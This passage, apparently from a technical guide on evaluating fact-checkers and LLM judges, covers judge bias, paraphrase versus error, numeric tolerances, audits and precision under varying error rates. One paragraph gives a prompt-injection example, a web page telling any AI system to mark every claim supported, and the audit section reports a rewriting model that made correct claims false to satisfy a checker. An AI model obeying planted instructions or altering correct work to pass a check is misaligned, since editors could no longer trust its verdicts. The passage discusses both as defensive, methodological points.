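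*Task Matters* (2025) gives a more pessimistic picture of newer models and suggests that the problem for judges may be growing. It reports that GPT-5.2's performance fell more steeply than other models' when a text conflicted with its knowledge. But the fall was on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge, so it could mean that the text swayed the model, which is the opposite of a judge ignoring its evidence. The results from Lee and colleagues are more direct evidence about judges.

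In a checker, this bias can cause both misses and false flags. If a record gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the answer gives 1998, a biased judge may pass the answer because 1998 matches its training data. If the answer faithfully repeats 2001, the same judge may flag it. The Harlow example would be fairly safe from this bias, because a model has learned nothing about an obscure cooperative that could override the record. Lee and colleagues found that judges failed more often when the replacement was a famous person.

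A team can run a similar test on its own judge by putting false values into copies of 100 record entries, writing answers that repeat those values, and asking the judge whether the altered entries support the answers. Every rejection is a false flag, because each answer matches its altered entry.

### When the evidence disagrees

If two supplied facts seem to conflict, the checker should first check whether they refer to different dates, units or definitions. Harlow's headcounts of 410 and 365, for example, don't conflict because they are for different years. If the conflict is real, the checker should return "conflicting", quote both passages and let an editor choose between them. Xu found that judges often choose one themselves when they aren't told what to do. The checker should choose only if someone has ranked the sources in advance, such as by preferring an annual report to a newspaper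 article, and the flag should then mention the rejected source.

If a supplied fact conflicts with the judge's background knowledge, the verdict should follow the supplied fact. The judge can add a separate note that the record may be wrong. For the answer that dates Google to 1998, the judge would return "contradicted" and suggest in the note that someone check the record's date. If the verdict and the note were combined, an editor couldn't tell whether to correct the answer or the record.

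A judge can be made to trust the supplied text too much. *Task Matters* warns that a model which follows its supplied text blindly is more open to prompt injection, in which a document contains hidden instructions for the model. For example, a web page about Harlow could include a line telling any AI system to mark every claim as supported. The judge should treat the supplied text as evidence about Harlow and never as instructions, and code outside the model should check that the passages the judge quotes exist.

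## Telling errors from acceptable rewording

A judge that has found the right passage still has to decide whether the answer's wording changes the meaning. "365 staff" means the same as "365 employees", but "365 members" would be wrong, because Harlow's members are farms.

### Seven changes to accept

A checker should accept seven kinds of change, each of which resembles an error. In the examples below, the Harlow record also gives the 2025 milk volume as 100 million litres.

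| Change | Supplied fact | Acceptable | Nearby error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 365 employees | "365 staff" | "365 members" |
| Alias | Harlow Dairy Cooperative | "the cooperative" | "Harlow Foods" |
| Rounding | 212 member farms | "more than 200 farms" | "more than 220 farms" |
| Unit conversion | 100 million litres | "about 26 million US gallons" | "about 22 million US gallons" |
| Sum or inference | 410 employees at the end of 2022, 365 at the end of 2025 | "45 fewer employees than three years earlier" | "Harlow dismissed 45 people" |
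| Broader term | A dairy cooperative | "a food business" | "a cheese maker" |
| Common knowledge | Reyes is chief executive | "Reyes runs Harlow" | "Reyes chairs Harlow's board" |

The wrong gallon figure comes from converting to imperial gallons, which are larger than American ones. The record contradicts "more than 220 farms". It neither supports nor contradicts "dismissed 45 people", because some of those employees may have retired, and Harlow may have hired others in the meantime.

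Replacing a term with a broader one keeps a statement true only in some sentences. If Harlow sells cheese, it sells food, but if it sells no cheese, it may still sell other food. Similarly, a statement about all member farms may not be true of all farms. A checker that accepts any broader term will miss errors in sentences with "no" or "all".

Inferences are harder to check than synonyms because the source never states them outright. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases. A sentence has *explicit support* if every event, relation and state in it has an equivalent in the document. It has *implicit support* if it follows from the document but some part has no direct equivalent. In one of the paper's examples, the document reports that Eugene was chosen to host the 2021 world athletics championships without a bidding process, and that Osaka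 had also received the 2007 event this way. A summary adds that this was "not the first time", which follows from the document although no sentence in it says so.

Both kinds of sentence should pass. Ding and colleagues suggest that software clear the explicit ones and people check the rest. This would save work because many summary sentences are close paraphrases.

Some sentences have two readings, only one of which the source supports. Another summary in the same study says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The protests did happen in 2007, but the document gives no date for the move. Ding and colleagues keep both verdicts and label the sentence ambiguous. An editor can fix it by moving the date, so the flag should suggest that change.

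### A detector that punished paraphrase

Exact word matching wrongly flags synonyms as errors, which can distort a comparison between models. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) built a detector for invented quantities in financial summaries and checked its results against the judgments of two people.

The detector looks for amounts with a currency, amounts without one, and claims that imply a quantity but give no figure, such as "revenue increased". For claims with no figure, it searches the source for the exact key word, here "increased". If the source has "sales grew" instead, the search fails and the detector flags the claim.

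| Type of claim | Example | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | Kappa between the two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 87 | 7 | 1 | 0.883 |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 39 | 2 | 34 | 0.657 |
| No figure | "revenue increased" | 19 | 9 | 16 | 0.451 |

Eight of the nine false flags on claims without figures were on faithful paraphrases by one model, the original Mistral 7B. Six of the seven false flags on currency amounts were on figures the same model had copied correctly from company filings.

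The detector flagged unsupported claims without figures in 17.9% of the original model's 240 summaries, but in only 3.8% of the 240 from a version fine-tuned on financial writing. Yet the fine-tuned version invented currency amounts in 82.5% of its summaries. Li and Liu inspected a sample of the original model's flagged claims and concluded that its true rate of unsupported claims without figures was near zero. Anyone who relied on the detector's rates for these claims would have chosen the worse model.

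Nine false flags is a small number to generalise from. The comparison also leaves out 40 outputs on which the two people disagreed about claims with no figure. Those were probably the hardest cases, so the detector's real error rate may be higher. The cause of the false flags is not completely clear either, because Li and Liu say that some of the flagged phrases, such as "remained stable", were already in the source, where the word search should have found them.

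### How close a number has to be

Rounding needs a stated limit. A simple measure of the gap is:

difference = |stated figure − supplied figure| / stated figure

The choice of limit can matter a lot. In a separate test by Li and Liu, a model trained on financial calculations got 6% of 50 answers exactly right, but 32% were within 1% of the correct value.

No single percentage tolerance works for every number, so the rule should depend on the wording. If the source gives 365 employees, "366 employees" is wrong even though it is off by less than 0.3%, because readers take a plain figure as exact. "About 350 employees" is harmless, though it is off by 4%. A percentage makes even less sense for years, since 1988 differs from 1987 by only 0.05%.

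| Wording | Rule | Passes | Gets a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain figure | The supplied figure rounds to it at the precision shown | "8%" for 8.2% | "366" for 365 |
| "About", "roughly" | The difference is at most 10% | "about 350" for 365 | "about 300" for 365 |
| "Nearly", "almost" | The supplied figure is lower, by at most 10% | "nearly 400" for 365 | "nearly a tenth" for 8% |
| "More than", "over" | The supplied figure is higher | "more than 200" for 212 | "more than 220" for 212 |
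| Date or period | The supplied date falls within the period | "the late 1980s" for 1987 | "1988" for 1987 |

This settles the debatable phrase in the Harlow answer. 8% is 20% less than 10%, so "nearly a tenth" is an error under a 10% limit. A news site that set its limit at 25% would accept it. "About a twelfth" would pass under either limit. Nothing in the research makes 10% the right number, but two people applying the same written limit will reach the same verdict. The flag should show the limit so that an editor knows the complaint is about precision.

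A checker should also do its arithmetic before it rounds. Harlow's headcount fell by 45, from 410 to 365. If the checker first rounded those figures to 400 and 370, it would calculate a fall of 30 and wrongly flag 45 as an error.

### Knowledge from outside the record

Common knowledge is the least clear-cut of the seven changes, because people know different things. Ding and colleagues give the example of a news story in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. In a model's summary, this becomes six wins at the Masters Tournament. Golf fans will see a paraphrase because they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, while other readers will see an unsupported claim.

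Ding and colleagues give such sentences a verdict of their own, "out-dependent". If *D* is the document, *E* is outside knowledge and *s* is the sentence, then *s* is out-dependent when:

*D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* and *E* together ⊨ *s*

Annotators who marked a sentence as out-dependent, meaning that outside knowledge supports it but the document doesn't, had to cite a reliable web page. On average, about 9% of the 2,044 sentences from model summaries were out-dependent. Even a strong model such as GPT-5 wrote unfaithful sentences about 6% of the time. If both rates held for one model, and a checker flagged every sentence the document didn't establish, about three in five flags would be on out-dependent sentences.

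The verdict covers two situations that an editor would probably treat differently. In the first, a reader who knows what a green jacket means can find the six wins in the story. In the second, the summary adds a true fact that no reader could get from the source, however well they understood it. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker" and a summary that calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added details are correct and helpful, but they come from outside the article.

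Additions like this were common. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries of BBC articles by BART, an early summarising model:

- 67.7% had support in the article.
- 15.5% had no support but were true.
- 14.8% had no support and were false, or the researchers could find nothing to confirm them.
- 1.9% misused something from the article.

So only about half of the unsupported details were errors of fact. Maynez and colleagues found a rate of over 90%, but they used different models and marked whole stretches of text, where one false word could make the entire stretch count as an error.

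Cao and colleagues also tried to separate the true additions from the false ones automatically. Their classifier compares how probable a name is with and without the article, assuming that the article does little to make a false name more likely. It also checks whether the name occurs in the article. The classifier judged factual correctness with 91.0% accuracy, while word matching alone reached 81.3%. For detecting missing support, the two methods were almost equal, at 93.1% and 92.9%. The probabilities helped mainly with judging truth, since a simple search can already show that a detail is missing from the article.

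Researchers have disagreed about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues argued that summarisers may use background knowledge if it improves the summary and the result is correct. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave such additions their own label, "benign". Annotators used it when the added content was clearly missing from the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supported it and a reader would accept or welcome it. They used "questionable" for cases on which people might disagree and "unwanted" for clear errors.

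Model rankings depend on which labels count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when Bao and colleagues counted only summaries with unwanted content, which were 49% of its summaries. When they also counted questionable and benign content, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh. The rates are high because the researchers picked passages whose summaries existing detectors had disagreed about, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

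The annotators found the new labels hard to apply. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.748 for the clear cases but 0.58 when questionable cases formed a separate group. In the first round, before any discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. Ding and colleagues, who reused the passages, attribute this to the definition of "benign", which depends on what a reader would welcome. Requiring a web page that confirms the claim is more objective.

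Detectors also did badly on FaithBench at first, with a best balanced accuracy of 57.7%, from GPT-4 Turbo. By May 2025, FaithJudge, the example-based method from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, reached 84.0% with o3-mini as the judge. Replacing only the judge with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lowered this to 60.8%. A vote among three or four judges scored between 80% and 81%, below the best single judge.

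### Seven judges under two criteria

A checker therefore needs a rule for whether a true addition counts as an error. In October 2026, Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect of getting this rule wrong. They had three small models each answer 300 questions from three public datasets, which produced 900 answers. A person labelled every answer for factual correctness, looking up any detail the short reference answer didn't settle. By this standard, 401 answers contained an error and 499 were correct.

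Seven LLM judges assessed the same answers with different prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, the judge had to flag any claim that the reference answer didn't support, without using outside knowledge. Under the correctness prompt, it had to flag contradictions and specific false details, but information missing from the reference did not count as an error in itself.

The difference was largest for GPT-5.4. On the 300 answers written by Llama 3 8B, it made 110 false flags and 1 miss with the faithfulness prompt, but 20 false flags and 13 misses with the correctness prompt. Adding up the published counts for all three answering models gives these totals:

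| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: false flags | Misses | Correctness prompt: false flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

The correctness prompt raised the share of GPT-5.4's flags that were right from 51% to 82%. With this prompt, every judge made fewer false flags but missed more errors. Llama 3 8B missed 260 of the 401 errors, even though it had passed all six simple cases that Valjakka and colleagues used to check that the judges understood the rule. Passing a few easy examples is therefore poor evidence that a judge will apply a rule well to real answers.

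The correctness prompt was also longer and included questions to work through, which might have explained the improvement. To test this, the researchers wrote a short correctness prompt and a long faithfulness prompt and ran all four versions on GPT-5-mini.

| Criterion | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 266 false flags, 13 misses | 317 false flags, 15 misses |
| Correctness | 60 false flags, 67 misses | 56 false flags, 60 misses |

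Most of the difference came from the choice of criterion. Extra instructions barely helped under the correctness criterion and increased false flags under the faithfulness criterion.

An entailment model did far worse than the judges. Valjakka and colleagues had it flag an answer whenever the probability that the reference supported it was below 0.5. It wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers and missed only six errors. The references were often a single word or name, and almost any full sentence contains something that one word can't support. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.01, the model wrongly flagged 187 answers and missed 120 errors.

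The researchers then tested directly whether extra detail was causing the false flags. They took 140 answers that two people both judged sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one to its core by deleting words without changing any. For example, an answer about the River Yarra kept Melbourne but lost the remark that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. People checked the results and rejected two. On the remaining 138 answers, GPT-5-mini's false-flag rate with the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Forty-five answers were no longer falsely flagged, while four became falsely flagged.

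This is good evidence that elaboration caused many of the false flags, though it may not account for the whole drop. The cuts removed about two thirds of the words, and a shorter answer gives a judge fewer things to misread. Cutting an equal amount of well-supported text from other answers would have helped separate the two effects. Length also mattered elsewhere in the study. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human label on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers, but on 18% to 19% of the complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

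GPT-5.4 followed its prompt, which was to flag anything missing from the reference, so these results don't show that it is a poor judge of faithfulness. Many of its 381 "false" flags would be correct if the answer had to stay within its sources, as a summary of a contract or a medical record should. We can't tell how many from this study, because nobody labelled the 900 answers for faithfulness.

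The same doubt applies to Claude Opus 4.7's 84 false flags. The model may have applied the faithfulness prompt more loosely and let true additions through despite the instruction. That would improve its results in this study but count as misses in a test of faithfulness. For Harlow, where an editor can check only against the supplied facts, the faithfulness criterion is better, and a true but unsupported detail should get the same flag as the Brightwater plant.

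### A paired rewording test

Anyone with a set of supplied facts can measure how well a checker separates errors from paraphrases. For each fact, write several faithful rewordings and several small edits that make it false, then count the flags on each list. For Harlow's 8% fall in milk volume, the lists might look like this:

| Faithful rewordings | False edits |
|---|---|
| Milk volume dropped by eight percent in 2025 | Milk volume rose by eight percent in 2025 |
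| Harlow handled 8% less milk in 2025 than in 2024 | Harlow handled 8% less milk in 2024 than in 2025 |
| In 2025 milk volume was 92% of the 2024 level | In 2025 milk volume was 8% of the 2024 level |
| Milk volume shrank by about a twelfth in 2025 | Milk volume shrank by about a third in 2025 |
| Harlow did not maintain its milk volume in 2025, which fell 8% | Milk volume did not fall in 2025 |

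The false edits need care because each one must contradict the record. The record doesn't cover the change in milk volume in 2024, so "Milk volume fell 8% in 2024" is absent from the record, not contradicted by it. The same is true of "Milk revenue fell 8% in 2025." Claims like these belong on a third list, along with some true additions. A faithfulness checker should flag everything on that list and a checker for contradicted facts should flag nothing, so the results will show which criterion a judge is applying, regardless of its prompt.

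Two people should check every item without knowing which list it came from, and set aside any they disagree on. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which describes a model trained to write difficult paraphrases of questions, similarly counts a wrong answer as a failure only if a separate check confirms that the paraphrase means the same as the original question. Without this step, a bad paraphrase would count against a checker that was right to flag it.

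Suppose a team writes five rewordings and five false edits for each of 40 facts, and runs three checkers on the resulting 400 sentences. The numbers are invented:

| Checker | Rewordings flagged | False edits flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 200 (45%) | 188 of 200 (94%) | 49 points |
| B | 6 of 200 (3%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 27 points |
| C | 16 of 200 (8%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 72 points |

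Testing only false edits would favor A, and testing only rewordings would favor B, but C is the best at telling false edits from rewordings. A checker that flagged every sentence would score perfectly on the false edits, but its gap would be zero because it would also flag every rewording.

Real judges can be just as lopsided. On the answers written by Mistral 7B, GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt caught all 153 errors but also flagged 144 of the 147 sound answers. Llama 3 8B with the correctness prompt flagged only two sound answers but missed 117 errors. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-sided design to test whether a model has forgotten one fact without losing others.

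Published tests sometimes cover only errors or only acceptable rewording. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers in seven ways that should preserve their accuracy. These included paraphrasing, swapping in synonyms, simplifying sentences and expressing a statement through an equivalent negation. They then compared six checkers' scores before and after the rewrites. All six checkers' scores shifted with some of the changes. Several checkers handled equivalent negations poorly, and AlignScore, a trained checker, gave much lower scores to paraphrased summaries of court judgments.

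MiniCheck's scores changed very little when GPT-4o reworded the summaries, but Mujahid and colleagues included no false edits, so their results can't show whether MiniCheck was recognising paraphrases or hardly reacting to anything. A checker that gave every summary the same score would also be perfectly stable, and in the LongNovel test, the same 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck could not tell flawed summaries of long texts from sound ones. Mujahid and colleagues ran an entailment check on GPT-4o's rewrites, but had no people confirm that the rewrites kept the meaning.

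The paired test can also show how much a verdict depends on phrasing. Checker C flags 8% of rewordings. If those flags fell at random, about 34% of facts (1 − 0.92⁵) would have at least one of their five rewordings flagged, so a user who rephrased a sound sentence a few times could well see a flag. In practice the false flags will probably cluster on a few difficult facts, which would lower that figure.

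Labelling each rewording with its type helps because different types need different repairs. If most of C's 16 false flags fall on unit conversions, a few lines of code may fix them, while false flags on aliases point to gaps in the record. However, 200 rewordings spread over seven types leaves fewer than 30 of each. Three flags among 28 unit conversions is a rate of 11%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 27%. A team that wants to compare types will need to write more examples of the ones that matter most in its own documents.

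## Measuring the checker and setting its thresholds

Real answers usually contain far fewer errors than a paired rewording test, and nobody knows in advance where those errors are. To learn what share of a checker's flags are correct on real answers, people have to read the flagged claims, along with some that the checker accepted.

### An audit of 606 flags

In November 2026, Masimov and colleagues published an audit of every flag that a checker raised on a set of answers about heart disease. They used a language model to draft 160 questions from their four European guidelines. Of these, 100 describe a patient, based on published case reports, and 60 ask for facts such as treatment thresholds. A practising internist reviewed them all. Each question then went through five steps:

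1. GPT-5.4 answered from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into claims and set aside those about the individual patient, which no guideline could confirm.
3. A search found five guideline passages for each remaining claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judged from those passages whether the claim was supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer to fix any refuted claims, in up to three rounds.

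The researchers ran this three times with each of four search set-ups, for 1,920 runs in all. The checker flagged 606 claims as refuted before any rewriting, and the researchers read all of them.

| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source, and the guideline didn't directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
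| The claim followed a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

So fewer than half the flags marked real errors. The choice of search made little difference:

| Search set-up | Flags | Real errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Small passages from the right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Small passages from the right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

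With about 150 flags per row, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance. The last set-up also had help because the researchers knew which section each question came from, information that many checkers lack.

Precision may be somewhat higher than these figures, because the internist confirmed the labels for real errors but not those for checker mistakes. GPT-5.4, used as a second checker, judged the same flags and agreed with the first checker on 113 of the 235 supposed mistakes. If all 113 were real errors, overall precision would be 66%. That is an upper limit, since two models can make the same mistake.

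The 606 flags covered only 160 distinct claims, because many flags marked the same claim in different runs. Of these claims, 59 were real errors. Twenty-five of the errors were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold or dose. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example from "should be considered" to "is recommended". Only six attributed something to a part of the guideline that didn't contain it.

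### What the checker missed

A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 errors, depending on the search set-up, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. However, each run started from a new answer, so a run could miss an error because its answer didn't contain it. Rerunning a checker on one fixed answer may therefore raise the catch rate by less.

These recall figures cover only errors that the checker flagged at least once. An error that it never flagged isn't among the 59, so true recall must be lower. To estimate how many errors the checker had accepted, Masimov and colleagues took 300 accepted claims and had GPT-5.4 judge them again. It disputed 11. The internist then reviewed all 11, plus 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong, as were two of the 89. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives:

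(11/300 × 3/11) + (289/300 × 2/89) = 3.2%

The 95% confidence interval for the 3.2% error rate runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. If 3.2% of the 14,274 claims the checker accepted are wrong, it missed about 452 errors. It caught 284, so its recall is roughly 284/736, or 39%, though the interval allows anything from 23% to 75%.

The checker wrongly flagged 322 of about 14,100 sound claims, a false-flag rate of 2.3%. Most of its flags were still false, because only about 5% of all the claims were wrong.

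### Harm from rewriting

The rewriting step fixed 38 of the 59 real errors and weakened another eight into claims that are easier to defend. It also turned 15 correct claims into errors, all after the checker had wrongly refuted them. A model that has to fix a correct statement may be able to satisfy the checker only by making the statement false.

After the last round, 76 claims in the final answers still had a "refuted" verdict. Of these, 49 were errors, including 17 that the rewriting had introduced, and the other 27 had been correct all along.

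Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. This figure counts only errors that the checker was still flagging, so it is not the error rate of the finished answers. If 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong, there is also about one unnoticed error for every four answers. The pipeline did clearly remove many of the errors it found.

Other audits have found higher precision. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked the verdicts of VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and compares each with web search results. Where two human annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 refutations, or 94%. That figure needs caution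 because the draft still has placeholders for some of its other audit results.

### Why precision depends on how common errors are

Let *π* be the share of claims that are wrong, *r* the checker's recall and *f* its false-flag rate. The checker rightly flags a share *πr* of all claims and wrongly flags a share (1 − *π*)*f*, so:

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Take a recall of 80.6% and a false-flag rate of 15.8%, the rates that Obeso and colleagues measured for their labelling model on planted errors. For 1,000 claims, the formula gives:

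| Claims that are wrong | Right flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 156 | 5% |
| 5% | 40 | 150 | 21% |
| 10% | 81 | 142 | 36% |
| 30% | 242 | 111 | 69% |
| 50% | 403 | 79 | 84% |

Every row uses the same checker. Better models make fewer errors, so a checker's precision can fall when a team upgrades the model that writes the answers, even if the checker works as before.

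*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how far off a team's precision estimate can be if the team ignores prevalence. A detector averaged 95.5% precision on two datasets in which 82% and 100% of the items were true positives. On a third dataset, where 10.5% were, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula had predicted.

Citation checkers have the same problem. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested them on references of which about 54% were fabricated or had false details. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the bad references but also flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. About 71% of its flags were right on that set, but only 4% would be right in a collection where 2% of the references were bad. When the model could search publication databases, it caught 96.7% of the bad references but flagged 47.8% of the valid ones, because it tended to flag a reference as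 soon as one search found nothing.

Balanced accuracy can hide these differences. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, about 35% of which contained an error. Three judges had almost the same balanced accuracy, between 82.5% and 82.7%. The last two columns of the table below apply the formula to their error rates.

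| Judge | Sound answers flagged | Flawed answers missed | Precision if 35% are flawed | Precision if 5% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 3.2% | 31.5% | 92% | 53% |
| Jev | 14.4% | 20.6% | 75% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 5.9% | 64% | 15% |

An editor checking mostly sound answers would find Perplexity Decider far less tiresome than GPT-6 Sol, but Perplexity Decider would flag fewer of the real errors.

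False flags also add up over a long answer. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, and an answer has 20 claims, all correct. If the mistakes are independent, the answer has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of getting at least one false flag. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a false-flag rate of about 0.26% per claim. Mistakes tend to cluster in difficult answers, so the real share of correct answers with a false flag would probably be lower than 33%.

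### Test sets that give the answer away

All these calculations need a recall and a false-flag rate, which often come from a published benchmark. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026) shows that some popular benchmarks can make detectors look much better than they are. It compares 22 detection methods on six test sets. Most of the methods look for signs of hallucination in a model's activations or word probabilities.

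In four of the six sets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. People or models wrote the two in different ways, so a method can learn to recognise the style of the false answers without detecting whether they are true. To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that has no access to the model and compares only the words in the two answers, giving rare words more weight. The table shows its AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B beside that of DRIFT, their own method, which trains a probe on how activations change between a model's layers.

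| Test set | Both answers in the prompt? | Word-similarity baseline | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | No | Not applicable | 0.47 |

On HaluEval, comparing words was almost perfect and slightly better than DRIFT. When the researchers replaced the ready-made answers with answers the model wrote freely, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is the most convincing result in the paper because it tests the same method on the same benchmark with and without the wording clues.

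Trained probes scored best once the giveaway was removed. On HaluBench, DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both reached 0.91, and both averaged 0.88 over 12 models. Several well-known methods that need no labelled examples scored 0.67 or less. On RAGTruth, nearly every method scored close to chance.

Some details are unreliable. The text puts the word baseline at about 0.50 on HaluBench, but the results table gives 0.77. If the table is right, wording could explain much of the probes' success there too. The text also puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, while the table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The formula for the baseline compares the two answers with each other, and the paper doesn't explain how each answer gets its own score.

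Methods that rely on the model's internal signals scored poorly on RAGTruth, but its errors can be detected by other means. In FlowX.AI's tests, small LLM judges that compared the answers with the source text had an AUROC of about 0.84.

A team can check its test set for superficial cues by training a simple classifier on the answers without the supplied facts. If the classifier can separate false answers from sound ones by length or word choice, a checker's high score on that set means little. In a paired rewording test, the same person or model should write both lists, in sentences of similar length.

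### How to audit a checker

The safest figures come from a team's own documents and answers. An audit can follow these steps:

1. Define an error for each of the four flags, and settle whether a true but unsupported claim counts as one.
2. Collect answers from ordinary use and run the checker on the same answers at least three times.
3. Sample the flagged claims, separately for each flag, and sample the accepted claims too.
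4. Mix the samples, remove the checker's verdicts, and have two people label every claim from the supplied facts.
5. Weight the results so that each group counts according to its share of all claims.
6. Report precision for each flag with a confidence interval, along with the error rate among accepted claims.

Amatya and colleagues' audit is a good model for the third and fourth steps. They sampled 300 claims from six versions of a model, with no more than one from any answer, so that a single bad answer couldn't dominate. Two of the researchers saw each claim with its surrounding sentences and the search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They could choose "cannot tell from evidence" and were told to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere. They still agreed on only 78% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.50. They also found that 24 of the 300 weren't claims at all, a fault in the splitting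 step that checking only the verdicts would miss.

Blind labelling matters because people who know that a checker flagged a claim may look harder for a fault. Masimov and colleagues' review of accepted claims was blind, but anyone reading their 606 flags knew that the checker had flagged each claim.

The size of the sample decides how much the result can show. If 70% of the flags in a sample are right, the 95% intervals are:

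| Flags read | Right | Interval for precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |

With 50 examples for each of the four flags, the audit gives only a rough estimate of each flag's precision. Pooling the examples would narrow the confidence interval but could hide a flag that is nearly always wrong. The audit should also record whether a flag marked the right kind of error. If an unbound-entity flag marks a correct name in a sentence with a wrong date, the editor may find the date error, but the entity check still failed.

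Estimating the error rate among accepted claims takes a larger sample than most people expect. If a sample of 100 accepted claims contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. In the cardiology audit, each percentage point of error among the accepted claims would mean about 143 missed errors, half as many as the checker caught. A second judge can make the reading more efficient. The claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 2% for the others, so it makes sense to read all the disputed claims and a random sample of the rest. The weighting in the fifth step corrects for reading a larger share of the disputed claims.

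Running the checker several times on the same answer and facts shows how stable its flags are. A claim flagged in one run but not the next is a borderline case for the checker. A team should decide in advance whether one flag in three runs is enough to count a claim as flagged, because that choice changes both recall and precision.

### Estimating the true number of errors

A dashboard that counts flags doesn't count errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that dates from 1978. In terms of flags, it is:

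true error rate = (share of claims flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The checker in the first section's example flagged 25 of 100 claims, with a recall of 75% and a false-flag rate of 12.5%. The formula gives an error rate of (0.25 − 0.125) / (0.75 − 0.125), or 20%, which matches the 20 errors a person found. Reporting the 25% flag rate would have overstated the model's error rate.

The correction depends on good estimates of *r* and *f*. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for one judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 10% of right ones, an interval narrower than ten percentage points would require about 200 hand-labelled answers. They suggest labelling about ten right and ten wrong answers first, then taking the rest from whichever group adds more uncertainty.

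According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the corrected figures can become unstable if the labelled sample is small, and biased if it differs from the answers in use. Mistakes by the human labellers also affect the figures. Recall measured against imperfect labels actually measures agreement with the labeller, according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026).

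### From costs to a threshold

The earlier rule for deciding when to flag claims from a model's memory set the cost of a false flag at 1. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a version that works for any pair of costs.

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is wrong, *F* the cost of a false flag and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging the claim costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, because the flag is false with probability 1 − *p*. Leaving it alone costs *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when:

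(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

*F* < *p*(*F* + *M*)

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The costs can be in money, minutes or anything else, as long as both use the same unit. Here are three invented cases, in minutes of work:

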